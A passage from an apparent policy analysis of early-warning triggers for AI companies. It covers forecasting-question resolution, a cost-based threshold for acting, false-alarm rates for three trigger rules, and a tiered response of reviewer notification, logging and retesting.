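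The question leaves out unreleased models and AI's share of the credit because outsiders can't check either. It also resolves to an estimate in cases where it would otherwise be cancelled. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has a similar clause. If no test settles that question, it resolves to its author's own probability, and the author promises not to trade. The draft questions in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council" to estimate quantities such as the size of the largest training run. The three people named in this question act as a small council, and using the median of their estimates limits the influence of any one of them.

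### When a trigger should fire

A company should act when the expected cost of missing a real doubling exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability that progress has doubled, $M$ the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, it should act when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability reaches 10%. In a forecasting question, however, a wrong "yes" is as bad as a wrong "no".

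The next table compares three rules, assuming that scores are off by about 2 points and that the old pace was 15 points a year. (For the 12-month rule it ignores the half-year condition.)

| Rule | Chance of firing at the old pace | At 1.5x | At 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points in 12 months | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 15 points in six months | 0.4% | 9% | 50% |
| 11 points in six months | 11% | 54% | 92% |

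The last rule is acceptable as a trigger. It would catch nearly every doubling within six months, though a company that checked twice a year would have a false alarm about once every five years if progress stayed at its old pace. The jump in the third test case would also set it off, because the best score rose 15 points in half a year.

The second test case is harder because compute growth is zero, so the index gains only 9 points in six months and the rule would usually not be triggered. The trigger therefore has two further conditions, and any one of the three is enough. It fires if the company can't rule out an AI factor of 1.5x, or if it sees at least a 10% chance that progress over the next 12 months will run at twice the baseline pace. It also fires when the data are missing, because a company that can no longer measure its own progress has no grounds to assume that nothing has changed.

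OpenAI has used this kind of early trigger for cyber capabilities. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met that threshold. If the tests had shown that it did not, the August announcement would still have been reasonable, even though it was a false alarm.

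Companies will tolerate false alarms only if the first response is undemanding. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a heavy burden to accept with an 11% error rate. In its July policy, Anthropic mentions that it might add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would require less demanding versions of its safeguards. The early trigger could work this way. When it fires, the company would tell its outside reviewer, log all AI research activity and retest its best model within a month. The more demanding measures would start if the 12-month milestone is met or if the reviewer can't rule out a doubling after the new tests. The company could stand down after two consecutive six-month periods in which none of the conditions holds, provided the reviewer agrees.
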